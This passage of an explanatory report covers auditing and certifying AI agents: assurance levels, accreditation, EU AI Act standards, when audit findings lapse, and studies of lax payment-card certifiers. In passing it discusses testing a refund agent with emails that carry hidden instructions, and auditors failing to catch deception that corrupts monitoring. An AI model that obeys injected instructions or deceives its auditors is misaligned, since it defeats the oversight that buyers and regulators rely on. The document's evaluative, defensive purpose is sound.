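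The supported version can also mislead a hurried reader, who may remember "refused every refund" and forget the three exceptions that appear two lines later. The auditor could reduce that risk by putting the exceptions first, although the retailer will probably object.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants have worded such conclusions for much longer than AI auditors have. Under ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work outside financial statements, they distinguish two levels of assurance. For limited assurance, the accountant does less work and gives a negative conclusion, that nothing has come to light to suggest the claim is wrong. For reasonable assurance, the accountant does enough work to give a positive opinion that the claim is correct in all material respects, which is a high level of confidence but not certainty.

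The difference would matter for the approval rule. An auditor who interviewed the manager, read the policy and checked 25 refunds at random would very probably have seen no exception, and could truthfully have written that nothing had come to their attention. To give a positive opinion, the auditor would have needed to do more work, such as running the query that found the three refunds.

A positive opinion might still have been favourable, because three refunds out of 4,000 are only 0.075% and an accountant could reasonably consider them immaterial. But the requirement covers any refund above 100 euros, so it allows no exceptions. A report that combines an opinion "in all material respects" with a strict security requirement should therefore state the number of exceptions beside the opinion, so the buyer can decide whether there are too many.

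Many software buyers ask suppliers for a SOC 2 report, which follows the rules of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. An accountancy firm examines a service company's controls against general criteria for security and, if the company chooses, for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. There are two types:

| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the accountant judges | Whether the company describes its controls fairly and has designed them suitably | The same, and whether the controls operated effectively |
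| Time covered | One date | A period, often between three and twelve months |
| What it could reveal about March | Nothing, if the date is 30 June | The three exceptions, if the accountant's tests find them |

A Type 2 report also lists the accountant's tests and their results, so a buyer can see whether the accountant queried all the refunds or looked at 25. That part is worth reading before the opinion.

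A SOC 2 report on the refund agent could be favourable without containing any evidence about the model. The company selects its own controls to meet the SOC 2 criteria, and the criteria don't specifically require the accountant to test the model by sending it emails with hidden instructions. The company may also exclude its suppliers' controls from the report, which accountants call the carve-out method.

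Suppliers often advertise themselves as "SOC 2 certified". The phrase is wrong, because the accountant gives an opinion and nobody issues a certificate.

### Who may issue a certificate

Certification is a third party's formal statement that a product, system or organisation meets a standard. Anyone can issue such a statement, so buyers need a way to judge the certifier. Accreditation helps them do this by formally recognising that a body is competent to certify. In the United Kingdom, for example, the national accreditation body UKAS assesses certifiers, and a certifier can lose its accreditation if its work is poor.

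For AI management systems, the certifier audits an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001, and the accreditation body assesses the certifier against ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025. ISO/IEC 42006 extends the general rules for certifiers of management systems with requirements specific to AI, including what auditors need to know about it. Certificates usually run for three years, with a shorter surveillance audit each year, so the refund agent might not have existed when the auditor visited.

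A product certificate would be closer to what the licence buyer wants. Product certifiers work under a different standard, ISO/IEC 17065, and their certificates should identify the product and the requirements it met. Before relying on one for an AI agent, the buyer should check that the certifier's accreditation covers product certification of AI agents, because a firm accredited for information security management may have no accreditation for testing them.

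Accreditation reduces the auditor's financial conflict of interest but doesn't remove it, because the retailer still chooses and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want payment to be independent of the result, but note that an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work. They suggest cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and audited companies, public disclosure of financial ties and, eventually, ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the company under audit.

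OWASP states that it does not certify "any vendors, verifiers or software", and it advises buyers to be careful with any third-party mark that claims certification against its supply chain standard. Firms may sell assessments as long as they do not present them as official OWASP certification. The same position appears in ASVS 5.0 and in version 0.0.1 of an earlier OWASP verification standard for applications built on language models.

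AISVS 1.0 is less explicit. OWASP's overview of the standard contains no statement about certification, even in its list of things AISVS is not. This probably changes little in practice, because OWASP's statement concerns vendors and software in general. A supplier that advertises official OWASP certification against AISVS would therefore need to produce evidence of a scheme that OWASP has not announced in that overview.

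Some private companies do certify against OWASP standards. The British certifier BSI, for example, has offered testing and certification against ASVS, and a buyer of that certificate relies on BSI's reputation and methods. Other companies claim less. Edgescan's *How Does Continuous Controls Validation Work For OWASP ASVS?* (2026) describes a service that matches known vulnerabilities to ASVS 5.0 requirements and shows which requirements are currently violated. It says this is not a formal certification audit, which is right because the service still reports only violations, though it labels them with requirement numbers.

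### How access limits the level of assurance

Limited and reasonable assurance come from fields in which the auditor can normally inspect the accounts, but an AI developer may let an auditor do no more than send questions to a model. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading AI companies, in which the auditor's access largely determines how strong a conclusion can be. The costs in the table are their own rough estimates.

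| Level | Typical time and access | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, some with safety filters off; statements from the company | Differences between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; a partial view inside key systems, samples of training logs, decision records, interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
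| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

More time doesn't make up for poor access. Suppose two developers offer the same model, but one also runs a copy internally with the safeguards removed. An auditor who can only query the public model will get the same answers from both companies, however long the audit lasts. The auditor can't tell from those answers which company has the second copy, so they have to either assume there isn't one or look for it some other way, such as by checking records of how the company uses its computers.

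The paper's sample conclusions show how the wording should change between AAL-1 and AAL-2. At AAL-1, the auditor might write, "Within our three-week evaluation using API access, we found no evidence" of a particular ability. (An API is an interface through which programs send requests to the model.) This is much like a limited assurance conclusion, because the auditor reports having searched and found nothing. At AAL-2, the auditor might make positive claims about what the company did, reporting that they reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure.

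Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They acknowledge that AAL-1 work wouldn't count as an audit in some other fields. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable and AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, and they expected AAL-2 to become achievable by the middle of the year.

The scheme is only proposed, and the paper describes its levels as preliminary sketches. Several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and would gain from more auditing. Each level also combines several things that can vary separately. For example, an auditor might have full access to a model but be barred from interviewing staff, and the paper does not say exactly how to grade that combination. Reporting the access for each part of the system would be clearer.

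If the refund agent's auditor, for example, borrowed the scheme, which isn't meant for shops, the work on the refund service would resemble AAL-2 or better, with source code, a year of records and interviews. The work on the rented model would fall short even of AAL-1, because an ordinary customer can't compare unreleased versions or switch off the supplier's safety filters. One overall level would either understate the evidence about the payment check or overstate the evidence about the model.

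When a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors may. If a model's supplier refuses, it seems too harsh to infer that the training data is poisoned, but the auditor can fairly conclude that the buyer should treat the supplier as unverified and limit what the model can do.

### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Paragraph 5 covers outsiders' attempts to change a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect. They would almost certainly not apply to the refund agent, because the Act reserves the high-risk category for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. They probably would apply if the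 retailer used the same model to judge whether customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments.

The Act relies on harmonised standards rather than naming a standard to audit against in Article 15. European standards bodies write these standards at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gains a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements the standard covers. Help Net Security's *17 draft Cyber Resilience Act standards are open for comment* (2026) explains the same mechanism under another EU law, where a regulator treats the product as lawful unless someone shows otherwise. The company no longer has to argue from first principles that its security is "appropriate", but a regulator can still rebut the presumption.

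Companies can use other standards or none, but then they have to argue for themselves that their system complies with the Act. The Act also lets providers carry out their own conformity assessment for most high-risk uses, so a system can lawfully reach the market without an outside auditor testing it.

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), the intended harmonised standard for the security part of Article 15, is still a draft. It entered its enquiry stage, in which national standards bodies comment, on 7 May 2026. CEN-CENELEC warn readers on the cover not to call it a European Standard. A formal vote is still to come, and the standards catalogue gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date. That date could slip too, since the committee submitted the draft to the enquiry more than eight months after the due date in the catalogue. The catalogue marks the draft as not harmonised, and the finished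 standard will give no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it.

The draft is still useful to an auditor because it has clauses on acceptance criteria for tests, on what the attacker is assumed to know and on the events in a system's life that call for testing, all of which audits of the refund agent needed. CEN-CENELEC do not promise security against all possible attacks. Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another measure if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. That flexibility makes sense while defences are immature, but two auditors may disagree about what counts as a justification.

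A separate draft standard covers management systems. According to Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, it should provide a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act, on quality management. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate should not assume that the certificate will provide the same presumption.

EN 304 223 is further through the standards process than prEN 18282. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* reports that national standards organisations have already approved EN 304 223 by vote, so an auditor can use it now. But it is a European Standard, not a harmonised one, so following it does not give a company a presumption of conformity with Article 15.

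TS 104 216, the companion document to EN 304 223 on assessing conformance, was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. An audit report that cites it should give the version and date, since an early draft could differ from the final text. techUK also expected the British government to align its voluntary code of practice on AI security with EN 304 223.

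A voluntary standard can gain legal force when a government builds it into a rule. Australia has done this with another ETSI standard, EN 303 645, which covers the security of consumer devices. IDM reports that makers of smart devices sold there have had to meet requirements based on it since 4 March 2026. An auditor working under such a rule knows which requirements to check, whereas Article 15 alone does not specify them.

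| Document | Standing | Use to an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Law, with duties not yet in effect | States aims; names no standard |
| prEN 18282 | Draft | Could become the standard to audit against for Article 15 |
| EN 304 223 | Published, voluntary | Can be audited against now, without a presumption of conformity |
| TS 104 216 | In development in January 2026 | A method for assessing conformance with EN 304 223 |

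US state bills on AI, such as Illinois SB 315 and California AB 1405, should be read the same way, because a legislature can order an audit or regulate auditors without choosing the requirements they check. AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, focused on auditors and would have required them to enrol with a state agency. Enrolment would help a buyer identify the auditor and find out where to complain, but the buyer would still have to ask which standard, version and level the auditor used.

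### When a report stops being valid

A system's owner can change it the day after an auditor reports on it. Brundage and colleagues propose that each certification state the conditions it rests on, such as the model version and safety settings, and that it lapse or drop to a lower level when one of them changes materially. They want auditors to review slow-changing areas such as governance once or twice a year, repeat the review after events such as a new release, and monitor the fastest-changing parts automatically. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)*, auditors should similarly check that significant changes lead to a new or updated independent assessment.

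A change rarely invalidates everything at once. The table takes three conclusions about the refund agent and three changes the retailer might make.

| Conclusion | New model version | New tool for issuing vouchers | Agent may now write approval records |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refund service refuses refunds above 100 euros without approval | Still holds, because the service's own code makes the check | Holds for refunds, but money can now leave as vouchers | Worthless as protection, because the agent could approve its own refunds |
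| None of 300 hostile emails led to a payment | Lapses | Lapses, because the model has new instructions and an attacker has a new target | No longer covers the worst case, because an email could now obtain more than 100 euros |
| Three of last year's 4,000 large refunds had no approval | Still true | Still true | Still true |

The last conclusion never expires because it is about the past, but it becomes less useful as a guide to the future. A buyer reading it three years later would want to know what had happened since.

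The new tool is the easiest of these changes to overlook, because everything the old report says about refunds remains accurate and none of the retailer's existing tests will start to fail. But an attacker who fools the agent could now get a voucher for 500 euros without any human approval. The auditor can list the agent's tools in the report and state that the conclusion about unapproved payments no longer applies if any tool is added.

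Somebody has to decide which changes are big enough to invalidate the report. Brundage and colleagues note that there is no consensus on this for AI, whereas financial auditors have thresholds for materiality. If every edit to the agent's instructions invalidated the whole report, a retailer that edited them weekly would never have a valid one. But if only a new model did, an employee could add "be generous with late parcels" and the report would still be valid. It is more practical to attach conditions to each conclusion separately. Editing an instruction would then invalidate the result of the 300-email test, which the auditor can rerun fairly easily, but not the result about the refund service's code.

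For the refund agent, the conditions might read:

> The email test result lapses after six months, or sooner if the retailer or its supplier changes the model, the agent's instructions, its tools, its permissions or the email filter. The result about refunds above 100 euros lapses when the retailer changes the refund service, adds another way for the agent to pay customers, or changes who can approve refunds or switch off the approval check.

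The six-month limit is there because the retailer may not learn of every change, especially one the supplier makes to the model.

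## What is known about whether audited systems are more secure

A buyer who has read the refund agent's audit report might still ask whether companies with such reports lose less money to attackers. A certificate can predict that only if the certified system meets the standard and meeting the standard makes attacks harder. Researchers have examined both conditions for older security standards, but not for AI systems.

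### Testing the companies that certify online shops

Merchants that take card payments have to meet PCI DSS, the card industry's data security standard. Most fill in a questionnaire and pay a company to scan their website for known flaws every quarter, without ever being audited. Generally, only merchants with more than a million card transactions a year need an on-site audit.

In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) tested how strict the scanning companies are by building a fake online shop with 35 planted flaws. Scanners can check for 29 of these from outside, but not the other six, such as storing card security codes in the database. The industry's rules require a shop to fix 26 of the 29 before it gets a certificate.

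Six companies scanned the shop, four of them from the industry's approved list. Each first scanned it with every flaw in place. For each company, the researchers then fixed only the flaws it required them to fix, ordered another scan and counted the flaws left in the version that passed.

| Price per year | Approved | Flaws detected, of 29 | Flaws left when certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,190 | Yes | 21 | 7 |
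| $250 | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| $2,995 and $495 (two companies using one scanning system) | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| $236 | No | 16 | 20 |
| $804 | No | 7 | 25 |

All six companies certified a shop that still had serious flaws. Price was a poor guide to quality. The most expensive company left more flaws than the one that charged $250, and it used the same system as a company that charged $495.

Some of the flaws are hard to find from outside. No payment card scanner found either of the two holes in the login pages through which an attacker could send commands to the database, although the shop's logs show between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests from each scanning company. Of four general-purpose website scanners, one found one of the holes and the other three found neither. The best payment card scanner falsely reported a hole of this type in the currency selector, and the researchers had to rewrite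 working code to get their certificate.

The companies' handling of the open database is harder to excuse. All six noticed that anyone on the internet could try to connect to it, which is an automatic failure under the scanning rules, but only two required a fix. Rahaman and colleagues conclude in the body of their paper that five of the six companies broke the scanning rules, but write in the abstract that all six did.

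They also checked 1,203 live websites that accept card payments, using a tool that could test for 17 of the 29 flaws without disrupting the sites. Of these sites, 1,031 (86%) had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them from certification.

That figure is probably less alarming than it sounds. The most common disqualifying flaw, found on 63% of sites, was loading scripts from other companies' servers without checking for tampering. An attacker can exploit this only by first altering the script. Flaws that are easier to exploit were less common: 14% of sites failed to redirect visitors from unencrypted to encrypted pages, 9% ran remote-access software with known vulnerabilities, and 5% exposed their database.

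Rahaman and colleagues could not confirm that the live sites had passed a scan. They reasonably assumed so because banks require shops to show that they comply. But some sites may have acquired their flaws since the last scan, and some banks may not read the reports. The experiment with the fake shop is therefore stronger evidence about certifiers than the survey, although it covered only six companies. It shows that a shop can be certified as conforming when it does not conform. Neither part of the study counted break-ins, so the study does not show how much conforming protects a shop.

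### Flaws in the standards

A company could also meet every requirement and still be insecure because the requirements are bad. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) looked for bad requirements in three US standards: the tax authority's rules for protecting tax records (IRS Publication 1075), PCI DSS, and a standard for managing the security of electricity grid systems (NERC CIP 007-6). They counted a control or policy as a flaw if it can lead to "sub-optimal security conditions when implemented as written".

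That definition is broad, since almost any rule could be better. Six researchers applied it line by line to the tax rules, then split into smaller groups for the other two documents. They dropped any flaw they couldn't all agree on. They rated the risk of each remaining flaw by estimating, from their own experience, how often it would cause trouble and how severe that trouble would be.

| Standard | Controls | Flaws | Flaws per 100 controls |
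|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Publication 1075 | 309 | 81 | 26 |
| PCI DSS 3.2 | 851 | 46 | 5 |
| NERC CIP 007-6 | 79 | 21 | 27 |

Stevens and colleagues call the electricity standard the strongest of the three, both qualitatively and quantitatively. It has the fewest flaws, but it is also by far the shortest, and it has slightly more flaws per control than the tax rules. The flaw counts are more useful for seeing what goes wrong than for ranking the standards.

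Of the 148 flaws, 76 were processes that the standard did not define fully enough to carry out securely, and another 24 were ambiguous wording. About two-thirds therefore came from missing or unclear detail, like the credential schedule that allowed a ten-year interval. PCI DSS, for example, required companies to correct the weaknesses that penetration testers found, but did not set a deadline or assign responsibility. One assessor told the researchers that companies often put off repairs, then assign one or two people full-time for 30 to 40 days before an inspection to finish in time.

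PCI DSS also told assessors to look for improperly stored card data in a sample of systems. Card numbers have a well-known format, so software could search every system for them. Sampling here is the same mistake as checking 25 refunds by hand when a query could cover all 4,000.

A few of the rules made security worse. The tax rules required staff to change their passwords regularly, which encourages people to write them down. Two PCI DSS checks applied only to companies that had installed a particular safeguard, so a company could avoid the checks by not installing it.

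The six researchers agreed closely, with values from 0.797 to 0.815 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. But they were all security specialists and might have agreed because they were trained to worry about the same things. To check their judgement, the researchers showed 49 of the flaws to four outside experts. A flaw counted as confirmed if an expert had seen its consequences in practice, and as plausible if the expert hadn't seen them but thought they could occur elsewhere.

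| Standard | Flaws shown | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Publication 1075 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| PCI DSS | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| NERC CIP 007-6 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 49 | 36 | 10 | 3 |

The researchers deliberately included most of the flaws they considered riskiest, so the 73% confirmation rate can't be generalized to all 148. The rate also depends on which experts were asked. The expert on the electricity standard, who had helped write several standards in its family, confirmed only one of nine flaws. He may have been defending his own work, but he also explained that some of the gaps are covered by other documents in the family, which the researchers had deliberately ignored.

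The two experts on the tax rules, who worked for New York City, rejected one flaw because the city encrypts whole tax records. The rules don't require this, so the flaw remains in the text, though it doesn't harm the city. Stevens and colleagues therefore give good evidence that a company can comply fully and still be insecure. Their study can't show how many compliant companies are insecure, because many do more than the standard requires.

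*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025), a preprint, makes a similar criticism of ISO/IEC 42001. The standard requires organisations to assess the risks of their AI systems, but according to the preprint it lacks a mature library of controls linked to specific AI threats. This too is a criticism of the standard's text, and a certified company may have chosen good controls on its own.

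### When the audited company pays

The retailer chooses and pays its own auditor, and shops choose and pay their own scanning companies. Rahaman and colleagues argue on economic grounds that a lenient scanning company might earn more than a strict one, because customers who keep failing may leave. They did not measure this, but their results show how many repairs a shop could avoid by choosing a lenient company. The strictest approved company made them repair 21 flaws, while another approved system certified the shop after ten repairs, and the same bank accepts both certificates.

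The organisation that runs PCI DSS can counter this by warning scanning companies or removing them from its list, and told the researchers that it routinely does so after customers complain. Complaints probably expose companies that annoy their customers, but a shop that passes too easily has little reason to complain, so the organisation also needs to test scanners itself. It does this with a test site whose planted flaws it keeps changing, so that companies can't tune their scanners to find only those flaws.

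Similar arrangements are spreading to other products. *“Belt and suspenders” or “just red tape”?*, by Mandal, Ami and colleagues, reports that licensed commercial laboratories now certify apps for internet-connected devices on behalf of regulators. A regulator can threaten to revoke a laboratory's licence, but the threat only works if somebody checks the laboratory's results.

The questionnaires depend even more on trust. The longest one for shops has 340 questions, and the researchers counted only 31 whose answers an outside scanner could verify automatically. The researchers also found no direct legal penalty for answering untruthfully, although a card company may fine a shop if a breach later reveals that it did not comply.

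In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up that sells compliance services, of supplying customers with fake security certificates. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, quotes an allegation that Delve worked so fast by skipping major requirements. Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, parted ways with it.

Delve denies the accusations. Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve* reports the company's claim that a malicious actor bought its service under false pretences, stole internal data and used it for a smear campaign. Delve says the posts mix fabricated claims, selected screenshots and data taken out of context. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, also admitted that Delve "grew too fast and fell short of our own standard", and offered customers free re-audits and penetration tests, and a new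 network of auditors.

These reports don't settle who is right, and one disputed case would not show how common fake audits are. The re-audits could be informative if Delve published the results. It would count strongly in the company's favour if independent auditors examined the same period and reached the same conclusions. A customer that received only a certificate can't check this for itself.

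### Evidence in favour of audits

Even the most lenient scanner required some repairs. To pass it, Rahaman and colleagues had to set a database password and stop visitors from browsing the shop's file directories. Comparing what the scanners required with the flaws on live sites also gives weak evidence that scanning works. The first column of figures shows the number of scanners whose certified version of the fake shop no longer had the flaw, and the second shows the share of live sites that had it.

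| Flaw | Scanners, of 6 | Live sites |
|---|---|---|
| Default database password | 6 | 0% |
| Browsable directories | 6 | 0% |
| Debugging feature (HTTP TRACE) left on | 6 | 4% |
| Expired encryption certificate | 5 | 1% |
| Old encryption protocol (TLS 1.0) | 4 | 62% |
| Database reachable from the internet | 2 | 5% |
| Server details visible | 1 | 21% |
| Scripts loaded without an integrity check | 1 | 63% |
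| Sensitive pages available without encryption | 0 | 14% |

Flaws that nearly every scanner required sites to fix are rare on live sites, and most of those they did not require sites to fix are more common. This pattern is some evidence that scans have an effect. The old encryption protocol is an exception, which Rahaman and colleagues attribute to shops wanting to serve customers with old browsers.

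The pattern has other possible explanations. Browsers warn visitors about expired certificates, so shops have a reason to renew them even without a scan. Scans may also require the repairs that are easiest to make, which shops would have made anyway. Ruling out these explanations would mean comparing shops that had scans with similar shops that didn't.

Comparing certified and uncertified companies isn't enough either, because companies that seek certification may differ from the rest. Suppose that attackers break into 2% of careful companies and 10% of careless ones each year, and that certification has no effect at all. If 80% of certified companies are careful, but only 30% of the others, the annual rates are:

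certified: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%

uncertified: 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 10% = 7.6%

Certified companies suffer less than half as many break-ins, and a certifier could truthfully advertise this, although its certificates prevented none of them. In general,

observed difference = effect of certification + difference that would have existed anyway

and here the whole difference of four percentage points comes from the second term. A buyer choosing between suppliers may not mind, since the certificate still helps to identify careful companies. It matters a great deal to a retailer deciding whether to pay for an audit, or to a government deciding whether to require one.

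The bias can also make certified companies look less secure than they are. Large companies that attract more attacks may be more likely to seek certification. Certified companies may also keep better logs and notice break-ins that others miss, which would raise their count of reported incidents. Penalties can distort the count further. The electricity expert told Stevens and colleagues that companies can face fines for violations they report themselves, which discourages them from looking for problems and sharing what they find.

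People who doubt certification often cite Target. Auditors certified the American retailer as compliant with PCI DSS in September 2013, and in a breach that November, thieves took the details of 40 million payment cards. The breach disproves any claim that certification guarantees safety, but many certified companies would still be breached even if the standard halved the number of breaches. The example doesn't show how many similar companies avoided a breach because of the standard.

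Insurers are well placed to collect better evidence, because they can ask customers which controls they have before selling them a policy, then see which ones claim. Data on individual controls, such as human approval of payments, would be more useful to the retailer than data on certificates, because the retailer could act on it directly. But selection is still a problem, since a company that has one good control probably has others. Claims data also leaves out losses too small to be worth claiming, probably including a 95-euro refund.

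### What can be said about AI systems

OWASP released AISVS 1.0 in the summer of 2026, so nobody can yet have followed a system for a full year after an audit against it. ISO/IEC 42001 has existed since December 2023, which is long enough to compare companies. But its certificates cover a management system, so a researcher studying whether certification protects agents would first have to find out which agents each certified company runs. The company behind AIUC-1 may be best placed to study this, because it also offers insurance and could link its test results to later insurance claims. It has a financial interest in learning which controls prevent losses, but also in selling certificates, so other researchers would need access to the data.

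Specialists think the methods for auditing AI still need work. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked the areas where progress would do most for AI security. Developing protocols and tools to audit and verify the security of AI companies and systems came seventh in importance, and writing specifications for top-tier red teaming came second in cost-effectiveness.

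These rankings are the opinions of a small group. Three of the authors who collected them work for Irregular, a company that sells red teaming and audits, and its researchers helped design the interviews. Gekker and colleagues disclose that the recommendations could expand Irregular's market. RAND, which employs several of the other authors, asked independent reviewers to check whether the method favoured such commercial interests.

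Audit protocols are not settled, so two certificates can represent quite different amounts of work. This makes it harder to interpret a study of whether audited systems are more secure. A study that averaged the results of thorough and superficial audits might find no benefit, even if the thorough ones prevented many thefts.

### A study that would answer the question

Suppose several hundred companies with agents like the retailer's volunteer for an audit against the same version and level of AISVS. Researchers randomly pick half of them for an audit now, and the others wait a year. Because the choice is random, careful and careless companies should be about equally common in both groups, so any sizeable difference between the groups at the end of the year is probably due to the audit. Every company eventually gets an audit, which should make recruiting easier.

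Successful attacks during the year are the obvious outcome to measure, but they may be too rare to compare reliably. The table shows roughly how many companies a study would need for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance threshold.

| Outcome | Without audit | With audit | Companies per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attack by real criminals | 2% | 1% | 2,300 |
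| Successful attack by real criminals | 10% | 5% | 430 |
| Successful attack by a hired red team | 50% | 30% | 90 |

Hired attackers therefore make the study much more practical, and the results don't depend on companies noticing and reporting thefts. The red team should spend the same time on every agent, adapt its attacks to each one, choose those attacks independently of the auditor's, and not know which companies have been audited. At 40 hours per agent, testing 180 agents would take 7,200 hours, which is expensive but not unreasonable. The researchers could still record real losses, but 90 companies per group would probably be too few to learn much from them.

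The attacks should come on unannounced dates spread over the year. If companies make repairs just before an audit and then neglect security, a test the week after the audit would exaggerate the audit's benefit.

A third group could receive the money that an audit costs and spend it on any security work it chose. Compliance also takes up staff time. One organisation that worked with Stevens and colleagues had assigned 10% of its workforce to compliance, and New York's compliance team spent about four months preparing for one inspection. If the third group did as well as the audited one, the retailer might be better off spending the money on a daily cap for refunds.

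Researchers could test AI certifiers sooner and much more cheaply by repeating the fake-shop experiment with an AI agent. They could build a refund agent whose 100-euro limit exists only in the model's instructions, give it a key that never expires, and submit it for certification. The six payment card scanners cost Rahaman and colleagues $1,198 in total, partly because two of them offered free trials. An AI audit would cost more, and the certifier's contract might forbid publication, as some of the scanning companies' terms did. A buyer or regulator that wants this evidence could refuse certificates from any certifier that doesn't allow such tests.
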